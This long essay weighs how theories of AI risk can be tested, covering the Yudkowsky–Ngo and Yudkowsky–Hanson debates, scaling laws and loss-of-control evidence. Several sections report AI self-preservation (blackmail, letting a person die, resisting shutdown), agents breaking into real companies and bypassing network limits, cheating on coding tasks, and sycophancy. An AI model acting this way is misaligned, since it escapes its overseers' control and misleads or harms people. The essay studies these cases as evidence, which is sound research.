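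Some commenters on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that the case for danger is logical and doesn't depend on experiments. They argue that if we can work out how an AI might feign good behaviour during training, we have reason to worry about future systems that could do it, even if present ones can't. This is a fair reason to think the danger is possible. To estimate how probable it is, we would also need to know how often training produces a system that wants to deceive us, and we can't learn that from logic alone.

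### How much an observation can teach

Christiano and Yudkowsky used a likelihood ratio to decide in advance how much the Olympiad bet should count. The same arithmetic shows what makes an observation a good test. Suppose we think a theory and its rival equally likely to be true. An observation has a 95 per cent chance of occurring if the theory is true and an 80 per cent chance if the rival is true. If it occurs, the probability of the theory becomes

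0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54 per cent

We learn almost nothing when a confident prediction comes true if the outcome was almost as likely under a rival theory. Suppose instead that an observation has a 60 per cent chance if the theory is true and a 10 per cent chance if the rival is. This is a far better test, even though the theorist is much less sure of the outcome.

| Chance if the theory is true | Chance if the rival is true | Belief in the theory if it occurs | Belief if it doesn't |
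|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The top row also shows why confident predictions are useful. If the observation does not occur, belief in the theory falls to 20 per cent, and it would take about eight successes of the same kind to offset that failure. But the failure is unlikely under either theory, so we may wait a long time before we learn much.

None of this requires the theorist to predict a specific form. Suppose one researcher believes that 30 per cent of AI models will resist being switched off in a standard test, and a critic believes that 10 per cent will. Neither claims to know which models. They test 20 models, and six resist. The likelihood ratio is

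(0.3/0.1)^6 × (0.7/0.9)^14 ≈ 22

and someone who began with even odds should now be about 96 per cent sure that the researcher's figure is better than the critic's. If only two resist, she should be about 9 per cent sure. A difference that would hardly show in one model becomes clear in 20.

The researcher and the critic have to agree on the test and state their figures before they see the results. They also have to check that the 20 models are independent of one another. If all of them come from two companies and learned from much the same text, then, like closely related species, they may provide no more evidence than three or four independent cases. The researcher's figure can be rough, such as "at least a quarter," but "some models will tend to resist" is too vague to use in the calculation.

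### Did expected utility theory predict anything?

The calculation works equally well for old observations, as long as the theorist would have chosen the same probabilities without knowing the result. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued about this in September 2021, when their written conversation turned to *expected utility theory*.

According to this theory, a rational agent assigns a value to each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a traveller values catching her flight at 100. The bus is free and has an 80 per cent chance of getting her there on time, while the taxi has a 95 per cent chance but costs her 10. The bus scores 80 and the taxi 85, so she takes the taxi. People whose choices fit no such scheme can lose money and gain nothing. If someone will always pay a little to swap an apple for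 a pear, a pear for a plum and a plum for an apple, a trader can repeat these swaps until he has no money left.

Yudkowsky infers that an AI able to solve many new problems will come to weigh outcomes and probabilities in roughly this way, and will put its resources into whatever it values most. Much of his pessimism depends on this inference. Ngo asked which successful predictions supported the theory. He argued that if it was as deep as Yudkowsky believed, it should have produced surprising predictions that we could check, as evolutionary theory has.

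Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions constantly come true but seem too obvious to count. For example, people want some things more than others, and when a regulation stops them from making money one way, they look for another. He compared this with evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. He said critics dismiss that prediction as common sense because they forget that, without evolution, animals might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills.

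A familiar fact can support a theory, but how much depends on the rival theory. The fact that people enjoy sex strongly supports evolution over the idea that animals acquired their tastes at random. The fact that people want some things more than others gives expected utility theory very little support, because almost any theory of choice would lead us to expect it.

Ngo thought that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they already have, and that predictions which might fail are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that we have only two major examples of general problem-solvers, natural selection and human beings, and must reason about them as well as we can. He thought that people who refuse to do so end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. For Ngo, having so few examples made it more worrying that the theory had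 not led to any successful predictions about them.

In the comments on the conversation, Ngo said he doubted whether the theory was precise enough to be wrong. If someone asked him how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, he said, he would not know where to begin. Money "flows" and markets can be "turbulent," but these are metaphors, and no economic forecast follows from them. Expected utility theory is exact in artificial problems that specify all the outcomes and their probabilities. Ngo suspected that it becomes more like a metaphor when applied to a future AI, and he wanted advance predictions because they are hard to make from a metaphor alone.

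Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was holding different kinds of ideas to the same standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, which astronomers could use to find Neptune. Calculus is a tool, and it would have been strange to ask Newton to justify it with a spectacular discovery before he applied it to the planets. The sensible question was whether the planets move as his equations describe. Yudkowsky argued that we should similarly ask how we know that an AI will resemble the agent in the theory. Ngo answered that astronomers know exactly what it means to apply calculus to a planet, but he could not tell what it meant to apply Yudkowsky's abstraction to an AI.

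Yudkowsky's question is a good one, and it is empirical. If his inference is correct, AI models should make more consistent choices as they become more capable. Researchers can check this by offering models many pairs of options and looking for circular preferences like the one in the fruit example. Ngo said that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but that people who can't examine them need some other sign that they are accurate. Otherwise, those people would have just as much reason to believe someone who claims a deep connection between advanced AI and capitalism, or between intelligence and ethics.

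Ngo also asked for the least impressive technology that Yudkowsky's model strongly ruled out before AI killed everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out few inventions. It mainly ruled out a period of ten years or so in which companies perfected and sold powerful AI until its effects were visible in economic growth. This is the kind of claim critics have asked for. It concerns the time before the catastrophe, doesn't depend on any particular system, and could turn out to be false.

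In the same conversation he said that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later he called this wording incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if." Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. This counts against the original sentence but hardly at all against the revised one, because a person who would not be surprised by an event might not be surprised if it failed to happen either.

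### Bacteria that don't waste energy

John Wentworth, a researcher who sympathised with Yudkowsky's side, answered Ngo's challenge with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B into A, which is useful because the balance of the two in its surroundings varies. Suppose each reaction uses one unit of energy. A bacterium that ran both at once would use energy only to end up with the same substances it started with, so we should expect it to switch one off.

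Wentworth generalised this. He predicted that at any given time we can assign a value v to every substance in the cell, including its energy carriers, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. If the cell is turning A into B, then

v(A) + v(energy) ≤ v(B)

and if it is also turning B into A, then

v(B) + v(energy) ≤ v(A)

Adding these together gives 2 · v(energy) ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy has any value to the cell. The same reasoning rules out longer circles of reactions that use up energy. Common sense is enough to rule out a circle of two, but biologists would need to calculate to find a longer one. The claim that such circles won't occur is a pattern prediction, since it doesn't tell us which reactions a given bacterium will run.

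Wentworth had not seen any experiments that checked this, but he expected that if a cell did break the rule, biologists would probably find a benefit they had overlooked. Another commenter objected that on this view a failed prediction couldn't count against the theory. Wentworth replied that the overlooked benefit was also a prediction, and that if biologists looked for it and found nothing, that would be strong evidence against the theory. In the 1970s, for example, biochemists proposed that bumblebees run a wasteful cycle of this kind to warm their flight muscles. If so, the cycle should run faster in cold bees than in warm ones, which we can measure.

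Wentworth's example shows that the theory can be precise outside artificial problems. But confirming its prediction would support Yudkowsky's view only a little, because natural selection already gives biologists reason to expect bacteria to use resources efficiently. Wentworth also says that a system can have consistent values without pursuing goals, and Yudkowsky's fears about AI concern the pursuit of goals.

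### Six kinds of misbehaviour

In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of cases as evidence that current AI systems "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness." Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, schemed and wrote self-spreading computer programs. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several companies' models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler." After an update, ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively. Conversations with language models drove some people to delusion, psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect such cases if AI systems have alien drives, but not if it is easy to make them nice.

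Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human. Hitler was a human being, and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter one another. They conclude that the cases fit a theory of "human drives" better. They add that such behaviour is rare in AI systems, as it is in people.

S.K. points to cases that look less human. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit, and two of Anthropic's models showed a similar quirk. Grok played Hitler with little encouragement. It had an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and almost no human would respond to that in the same way. S.K. also doubts that human drives would make AI safe, since preventing misbehaviour could then be as hard as stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. A reader of the repost similarly argued that a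 superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

We can compare the three theories with invented figures. Suppose that we begin by thinking them equally likely, and that they give the following chances of finding misbehaviour of this general kind:

| Theory | Chance of finding such cases | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 95% | 33% | 51% |
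| Human drives | 80% | 33% | 43% |
| Easy to make AI nice | 10% | 33% | 5% |

On these figures, the list is strong evidence that making AI nice isn't easy, but hardly any evidence that its drives are alien. Yudkowsky and Soares compared their theory with the bottom row, while Barnett and colleagues compared it with the middle one. People who believe that good behaviour is easy to obtain could also reject the 10 per cent figure, since they might expect some terrible conversations among the enormous number that take place daily. To answer them, we would need to know how often such cases occur, which we can't learn from a list of striking examples.

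The theory of human drives rules out very little if any human precedent counts as support, because human beings have done nearly every harmful thing that a language model could do in words. Barnett and colleagues should therefore also say what misbehaviour would surprise them. The spirals might be an example, although the models were also trained on plenty of human mysticism.

Another reader of the repost argued that MIRI and Yudkowsky deserve no special credit for foreseeing failures like Claude's cheating, because researchers had noticed such behaviour in the 1990s. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) reports that a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In 2004 a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive back and forth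 along one straight stretch. Anyone who knew this work could have expected a model to exploit flaws in its rewards, whatever they believed about alien drives.

An observation can support a theory only if its absence would have counted against it. Suppose an observation has a 60 per cent chance of occurring if the theory is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Starting from even odds, the observation has a 35 per cent chance of occurring, which would raise belief in the theory to 86 per cent, and a 65 per cent chance of not occurring, which would lower it to 31 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the original 50 per cent. We can therefore also judge a list of confirmations by asking whether the people who compiled it would have become less confident if none of the cases had occurred. One commenter on the Mechanize essay guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares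 would not have. If so, the cases should not make them more confident either.

### Agents that broke into real companies

In 2026 AI companies disclosed more serious cases. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a July test of their hacking skills, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main purpose seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

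An agent that attacks a company to learn how a test works fits what both sides had written beforehand. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that advanced systems would tend to acquire resources whatever their goals, and access to a company's computers is a resource. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. They also expected AI systems to pass through a stage in which they could resist control in some circumstances but not in others. The events count much more heavily against anyone who thought that instructions and isolation would reliably keep agents within their limits than against either side.

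They are also weaker evidence about the agents' aims than they might seem. The agents were taking hacking tests, so breaking into computers was close to what the testers had asked for. If an agent had broken into a company while booking a flight, that would have been much stronger evidence of an unintended aim.

The theories differ more about what should happen next. Barnett and colleagues think developers make AI safer by releasing it, observing problems and fixing them, and say this is how language models became more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They should therefore expect serious unauthorised actions to become rarer on tasks of comparable difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares believe such fixes change how a model behaves without giving it the intended aims, so they should expect new kinds of misbehaviour as models become more capable.

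To compare these expectations, we need to know how many tasks the agents attempted as well as how many incidents occurred. If the incident rate per task fell to a tenth while companies gave their agents 20 times as many tasks, incidents would double even though the agents had become safer. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) describes another OpenAI agent that got round its network restrictions on 20 September. Without a count of the agents that respected those restrictions, we can't say which theory this case supports.

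### The debate of 2008

Forecasts made long ago are useful because nobody could have adjusted them to fit later events. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began a debate on Hanson's blog that continued in writing and in person until 2013. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would improve itself so quickly that within weeks or hours it would be far more intelligent than anything else. They called this "FOOM." Hanson thought that AI would make the whole economy grow faster, with many firms and systems improving together.

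They also disagreed about method. Yudkowsky defended what he called the *weak inside view*. He thought that when something is truly new, past cases are too different to guide us, so we should look at its causes and draw rough, qualitative conclusions. Hanson preferred abstractions, such as those of economics, that had already proved useful for prediction elsewhere. He feared that a theorist who builds a new abstraction from past data can't tell whether it explains the data or has only been fitted to them.

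In 2023 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through some 700 pages of their debate, looking for claims that events had since tested. The criterion was which man's readers the following 15 years would have surprised less, which is an informal likelihood ratio. Five questions seemed fairly clear:

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Judged closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
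| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The question about computing power was perhaps the most important. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. He based this partly on evolution, attributing most of the difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans to better algorithms rather than bigger brains. But the current AI boom began in 2012, when graphics chips made much bigger networks practical, and over the next eight years the computation used in machine learning runs doubled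 about every six months. Yudkowsky's theory fit the facts about brains but led him to the wrong expectation about computers, which is the danger Hanson had described.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson did a little better, and that it is wise not to rely heavily on abstractions that have not yet yielded good predictions. Commenters disputed several of its verdicts. One thought Yudkowsky did better on the question about sharing, because companies mostly train each new system from scratch. Researchers can combine two networks by averaging their parameters, but another commenter pointed out that this works only if the two began training together. On computing power, one reader thought that people in 2008 would have got further with today's research papers than with today's chips.

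Another objection concerns Cyc, a project Hanson admired because he thought an AI would need a great deal of hand-entered knowledge. One commenter argued that on this view deep learning should hardly have worked at all, because it uses one simple design that learns almost everything from data. If the commenter is right, the success of deep learning was a bigger surprise for Hanson than his single lost point suggests.

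The result also depends on how we divide the questions. Hanson gained one point because systems share what they learn and another because they share improvements, but he derived both predictions from the idea that designs would become standard. If we count them as one, the score is tied at two. Five questions are too few to show which method is better, especially when one person chose and judged them all.

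Some claims were too vague to score. Yudkowsky has said that he argued in the debate for simple designs that would work across many fields, and that GPT-3 proved him more right than he had expected. The essay's author searched the text for words Yudkowsky remembered using, such as "car" and "cortex," and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much an AI would need accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side. But language models, which are far more general, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. One reviewer compared people whose predictions still need interpreting after the event to astrologers, who are good at writing things that later readers will take as correct.

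In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on how an AI might improve itself and overlooked the more boring possibility that companies would make rapid progress by using far more computing power. He did not think this refuted his idea about self-improvement. He said he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument to predict the future also assumes that nothing else will make it much less relevant, and that if this assumption is false, the argument is incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state the assumption out loud.

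## What standard should a theory of AI progress or risk meet?

Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that people who forecast from a theory should state which other conditions they assume will stay the same. Biologists, philosophers, social scientists and policy analysts have proposed further requirements, which sometimes conflict. A theory that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

### What a model leaves out

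Animals compete, age, migrate and evolve all at once. A biologist who tried to model all of this together might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Even if she solved the equations, she would not understand the answer. Levins (1966) concluded in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that biologists have to simplify, and that they can't maximize generality, realism and precision in the same model.

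Levins's colleagues gave up different things. Fishery biologists could forecast the numbers of one kind of fish precisely, but only by studying its particular situation. Physicists who moved into biology wrote general equations with exact solutions, but accepted assumptions that no real animal meets, much as they would ignore friction. Levins preferred models that were general and realistic but imprecise. Such models can predict, for example, that something will be larger in the tropics than in temperate regions, but not by how much.

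Theories of AI involve similar choices. DeepMind's formula gives the loss to several decimal places, but only for one kind of network trained on one kind of data. Turner and colleagues' theorem is exact and covers any finite world, but it applies only to agents that behave optimally. Hendrycks's selection argument applies wherever firms copy AI systems, but it predicts at most a direction, which can still be wrong. Levins could compare islands with mainlands, and a defender of an imprecise theory of AI should likewise be able to name two groups of systems or companies and say which will show more of the predicted trait.

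In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that the three virtues need not conflict. They compared two equations for the growth of a population of N animals:

dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + aN²

In the lower equation, a is usually a negative number that represents crowding. If a is zero, we get the upper equation back, so the lower one covers more cases. Once someone has filled in r and a, its forecasts are just as precise as those of the upper one.

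Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never denied that people can improve a poor model in every respect at once. The trade-off arises when a model is already about as good as anyone can make it. Adding a term for crowding also takes work, because crowding has to be measured, and poor measurements may make the forecast worse. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, likewise treats the trade-off as a fact about how people build models. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to such practical limits.

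More detail can even make a model less realistic. Plants need nutrients, but a modeller who lists only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. Similarly, "AI progress depends on resources and ideas" is vague but true, while a detailed model covering only chips and electricity implies that new training methods don't matter, although they mattered a great deal for scores on the MATH test.

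Levins also pointed out that the same model can support claims of different strength. A scientist may use it to predict an outcome, to say what would happen if nothing interfered, or only to say which way a process pushes. Evidence that competition pushes AI systems towards selfishness would not, by itself, justify claiming that they will become selfish.

### When different models agree

Every model contains false assumptions, and a result might depend on one of them. To check for this, Levins suggested deriving the result from several models that share a central idea but make different simplifications. He called a result that follows from all of them a *robust theorem*.

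Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, illustrates this with a famous model of predators and their prey. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, it is:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = −γy + δxy

In the Lotka-Volterra model, prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ, while β and δ determine how much each encounter harms the prey and feeds the predators. Over time the prey average γ/δ and the predators α/β. If α is 0.6, β 0.02, γ 0.4 and δ 0.002, the averages are 200 prey and 30 predators. Suppose the prey are pests, and a farmer sprays a poison that kills both species at an extra rate of 0.1. The averages become 0.5/0.002 = 250 prey and 0.5/0.02 = 25 predators, so the farmer ends up with more pests. The original model assumes that prey can't hide, but later modellers let them hide and still found that the poison helps the prey.

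Some results don't hold when a model's assumptions change. In one simple equation, populations that breed faster have a lower average size, but Levins noted that adding some extra deaths from predators can reverse this. He concluded that nobody should assert the original result as a biological fact.

Orzack and Sober replied that if all the models are false, their agreement doesn't make the result true. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, thinks Orzack and Sober's most serious objection is that nobody has shown how to ensure the models are independent. Levins answered that the models are supposed to share a core. If a result survives every plausible change to the other assumptions, it follows from the core, and observation must then show whether the core is true. Lehtinen accepts that agreement among models can't provide empirical support by itself. It shows what a result depends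 on, and so what to check.

Comparing models helps assess instrumental convergence, which several people have now modelled. Turner and colleagues found that agents tend to keep their options open, and so did Gallow. But Gallow found no general tendency to acquire resources, so that part of Bostrom's list of instrumental goals is not robust. All these models treat an agent's goals as randomly drawn, so even agreement among many of them can't show that training produces goals of that kind.

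### How something could happen

The philosopher William Dray introduced the idea of a *how-possibly explanation* in 1957, in reply to Hempel. According to Pearson's *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (2018), we want such an explanation when an event seems impossible, and it succeeds if it shows that the event could have happened. A *how-actually explanation* describes what did happen. Suppose a photograph shows a cow standing on the roof of a house. Learning that the house is built into a hillside, with the roof meeting the grass at the back, explains how the cow could have got there, although it may actually have got there another way.

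Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, thought that how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ in how much evidence supports them. For example, some grass tolerates copper in the soil around old mines. To show that this tolerance is an adaptation, Brandon would want evidence that tolerant plants do better there, a reason why they do, evidence that seedlings inherit the tolerance, information about how much the population mixes with its neighbours, and evidence that its ancestors lacked the trait. With only some of this, we know how the tolerance might have arisen. Dray and, more recently, Patrick Forber thought that some how-possibly explanations are complete answers to a different question. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, finds surprisingly little agreement about where to draw the line. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly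 explanations?*, draws it by whether the explainer claims to give a possible explanation or an actual one.

That distinction applies to scenarios of AI catastrophe, which can be very detailed even when they are meant only to show that something is possible. The story of Sable is a reply to people who think that a computer program has no way to kill anyone. But adding convincing detail gives us no reason to think the story is likely. To argue that AI will cause a catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence for the causes they believe would operate in every version of the story.

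A scenario may also stop short of the outcome it is meant to illustrate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation from a permanent end point such as extinction. In simplified form, its calculation is:

P(end point) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given catastrophe) + P(end point without such a catastrophe)

The last term covers cases such as people gradually and permanently losing power to AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, the chance of failing to recover from it is 5 per cent, and the chance of the gradual route is 0.3 per cent. Multiplying the first two and adding the third gives a total of 0.8 per cent. A story in which an AI releases a plague supports only the 10 per cent figure. Showing that nobody would survive and rebuild takes a separate argument.

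In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence for some of the steps by grading 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception and an AI's ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each experiment measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible," meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely.

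The evidence was broadest for strategic deception. The two studies of self-copying pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself. The most rigorous study counted against it, and the two studies that favoured it could not distinguish such knowledge from memorised text. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues think this may be impossible to fix for the most dangerous abilities, because nobody can responsibly test them under realistic conditions. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the break-ins of 2026, which reached real companies.

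Some of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The team also chose studies partly for being influential, which probably favoured striking results. Their cautious verdict is more credible as a result, because any bias should have pushed them towards a bolder one.

### Explanations that have to predict

Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts proposed a stricter standard in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017). They argued that social scientists tend to value explanations that make sense of behaviour and pay too little attention to how well those explanations predict it. They wanted researchers to agree on standard ways of testing predictions, to find out how predictable an outcome is, and to judge explanations partly by their predictive accuracy. Using data on how posts spread on Twitter, they showed that the same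 model can look good or bad depending on what researchers use it to predict and how they score it.

We need to know how predictable an outcome is to judge how well a theory forecasts it. The best possible forecast of a fair die is right one time in six, so a forecaster who matches that rate cannot improve. A theory that was right 60 per cent of the time could still improve a great deal if the best possible forecast were right 95 per cent of the time.

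Matthew Salganik and colleagues later tried this kind of test on a large scale. They gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades and eviction. In 2020 they reported that the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple four-variable model. A team that compared its complex model only with guesswork might have overestimated how much it had learned.

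Critics doubt that predictive accuracy is a good measure of explanation. Replying to an article by Watts, the sociologists Catherine Turco and Ezra Zuckerman defended the value of understanding why people act as they do. The statistician Galit Shmueli had already shown in 2010 that a false but simple model can predict better than the true one, because each extra quantity estimated from limited data adds error. A model may also predict well from a correlation that breaks down when someone intervenes. For example, a barometer predicts storms, but changing its reading doesn't prevent them.

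*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) recommends predicting what will happen under conditions that differ from those in the data, including after an intervention. DeepMind did something like this when it used its formula to choose a new balance between network size and the amount of training text, and then trained Chinchilla at that balance. Someone who extends METR's time-horizon line predicts only that the existing trend will continue.

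This standard suits theories about things we can observe many times, such as test scores, sales of AI systems or unauthorised actions by agents. If an event can happen only once, we cannot count successful forecasts of it, so we can apply the standard only to the theory's other predictions.

### Should governments act on a tendency?

A government may have to decide before such tests are possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, thinks it can ignore warnings of extinction. According to the reconstruction in *Why They Disagree* (2025), he considers untestable claims closer to religion than to science and says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. But we may need less proof to take a modest precaution against a disaster than to believe it will happen, just as few people who insure their houses believe they will burn down.

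Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a number on the risk, though they don't claim that it is zero. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. No comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The typical superforecaster said 0.38 per cent.

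A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that we should trust their estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never says less than 1 per cent, and so would give a one-in-a-million risk a probability of 1 per cent. By their calculation, it would take at least a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. This assumes that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions and were scored with the logarithmic rule, about 100,000 would be enough, or roughly a thousand if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1 per cent. Overestimates of rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but a record on other rare events would still be little evidence of how well someone forecasts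 extinction.

They add that a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it limits. For example, restricting the release of open models burdens the companies and researchers who use them, and a forecasters' guess of 3 per cent is a poor justification for doing so.

As Kraus says, if nobody can justify a risk estimate of 10 per cent, nobody can justify one of almost zero either. A government can also sometimes choose without a precise figure. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. At a cost of $1 billion, it is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1 per cent. At $100 billion, the chance must be above 10 per cent. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1 or 8 per cent should therefore agree to buy the precaution at the lower price and reject it at the higher one. This reasoning fails if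 we treat the loss as practically infinite, because even a baseless guess of one in a billion would then justify any expense. So we still need some reason to think that the danger is real, and a well-grounded tendency can provide one.

Governments have acted on predictions of a tendency. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had published the measurements that tied the hole to chlorine.

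Acting early can also be a mistake. In 1976 American officials found a strain of influenza at an army base in New Jersey that seemed to resemble the deadly strain of 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, some of whom developed a paralysing nerve disease, but the pandemic never came. The evidence for the threat to ozone was already stronger at the time. Chemists had measured the reactions that destroy ozone, and by 1977 balloon instruments had found chlorine monoxide, a by-product that the theory of ozone depletion required, high in the atmosphere. The fear of influenza rested largely on the resemblance to the 1918 strain, and the virus did not spread beyond the base.

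The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma." AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report says that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative.

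Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in better tests rather than dismissal or alarm. They also want regulators to expect less evidence for risks that are hard to study. That is reasonable where a realistic experiment would be dangerous, but it could become an excuse for offering too little evidence. Theorists who can't run the experiment should offer more evidence of other kinds, as the chemists did with their balloons.

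### A checklist

These standards suggest five questions to ask about any theory of AI development.

- What causes the change? Without a cause, we can't tell when a trend will stop.
- Under what conditions does the theory apply? The theorist should state them before she sees the result.
- Which outcomes does it forbid?
- What should we observe before the end point? This matters most when the end point is a disaster.
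- Does it do better than a simple rival, such as a straight line or common sense?

The table applies them to the theories discussed so far.

| Theory | Cause | Conditions | Forbidden outcomes | Earlier consequence | Better than a simple rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Partly: small networks and scarce text cause error, but the formula doesn't explain its exponents | Yes: one kind of network and data | Yes: a loss well off the curve | Yes: every new model is a test | Yes for loss, no for particular abilities |
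| Time-horizon extrapolation | No: it extends a line, though computation may be the cause | Partly: it covers software tasks but not what keeps growth steady | Yes, if the forecaster fixes the doubling time in advance | Yes, until METR ran short of long tasks | Partly: closer than a straight line, but much too low |
| Selection argument | Yes: firms copy some systems more than others | Partly: it requires competition, but not a known reason for copying | Partly: restricted systems that lose customers yet gain ground | Yes: lax systems should spread, which someone could measure | Not shown: buyers may simply get the traits they want |
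| Instrumental convergence | Yes: power helps with most goals | Partly: clear for ideal agents, unclear for trained ones | Partly: capable agents that mostly accept shutdown without training for it | Yes: such agents should resist more often than trained ones | Not shown: models may imitate human self-preservation |
| Superintelligence ends in catastrophe | Yes: training gives unintended aims, which compete with human needs | Partly: present methods, with no clear limit | Yes, but the clearest one comes too late to help | Partly: no decade of growth from powerful AI first | Not shown: gradual correction of faults also fits the incidents so far |

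The entry on time horizons is based on a comparison anyone can repeat. A straight line through the best time horizons of March 2023 and February 2025 gives about an hour and a half for February 2026, and the seven-month doubling time gives about three hours. METR measured about 12 hours.

The "partly" for the selection argument could become a "yes" if someone found out what makes firms copy an agent, so it is less damaging than it looks. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023) shows what happens without that knowledge. It imagines two countries run by AI. One devotes itself to its people, while the other invests in resources and technology and eventually takes over. The essay concludes that people should keep an economic role, but concedes that steering events "requires specifics" and that someone must still turn the principle into regulations.

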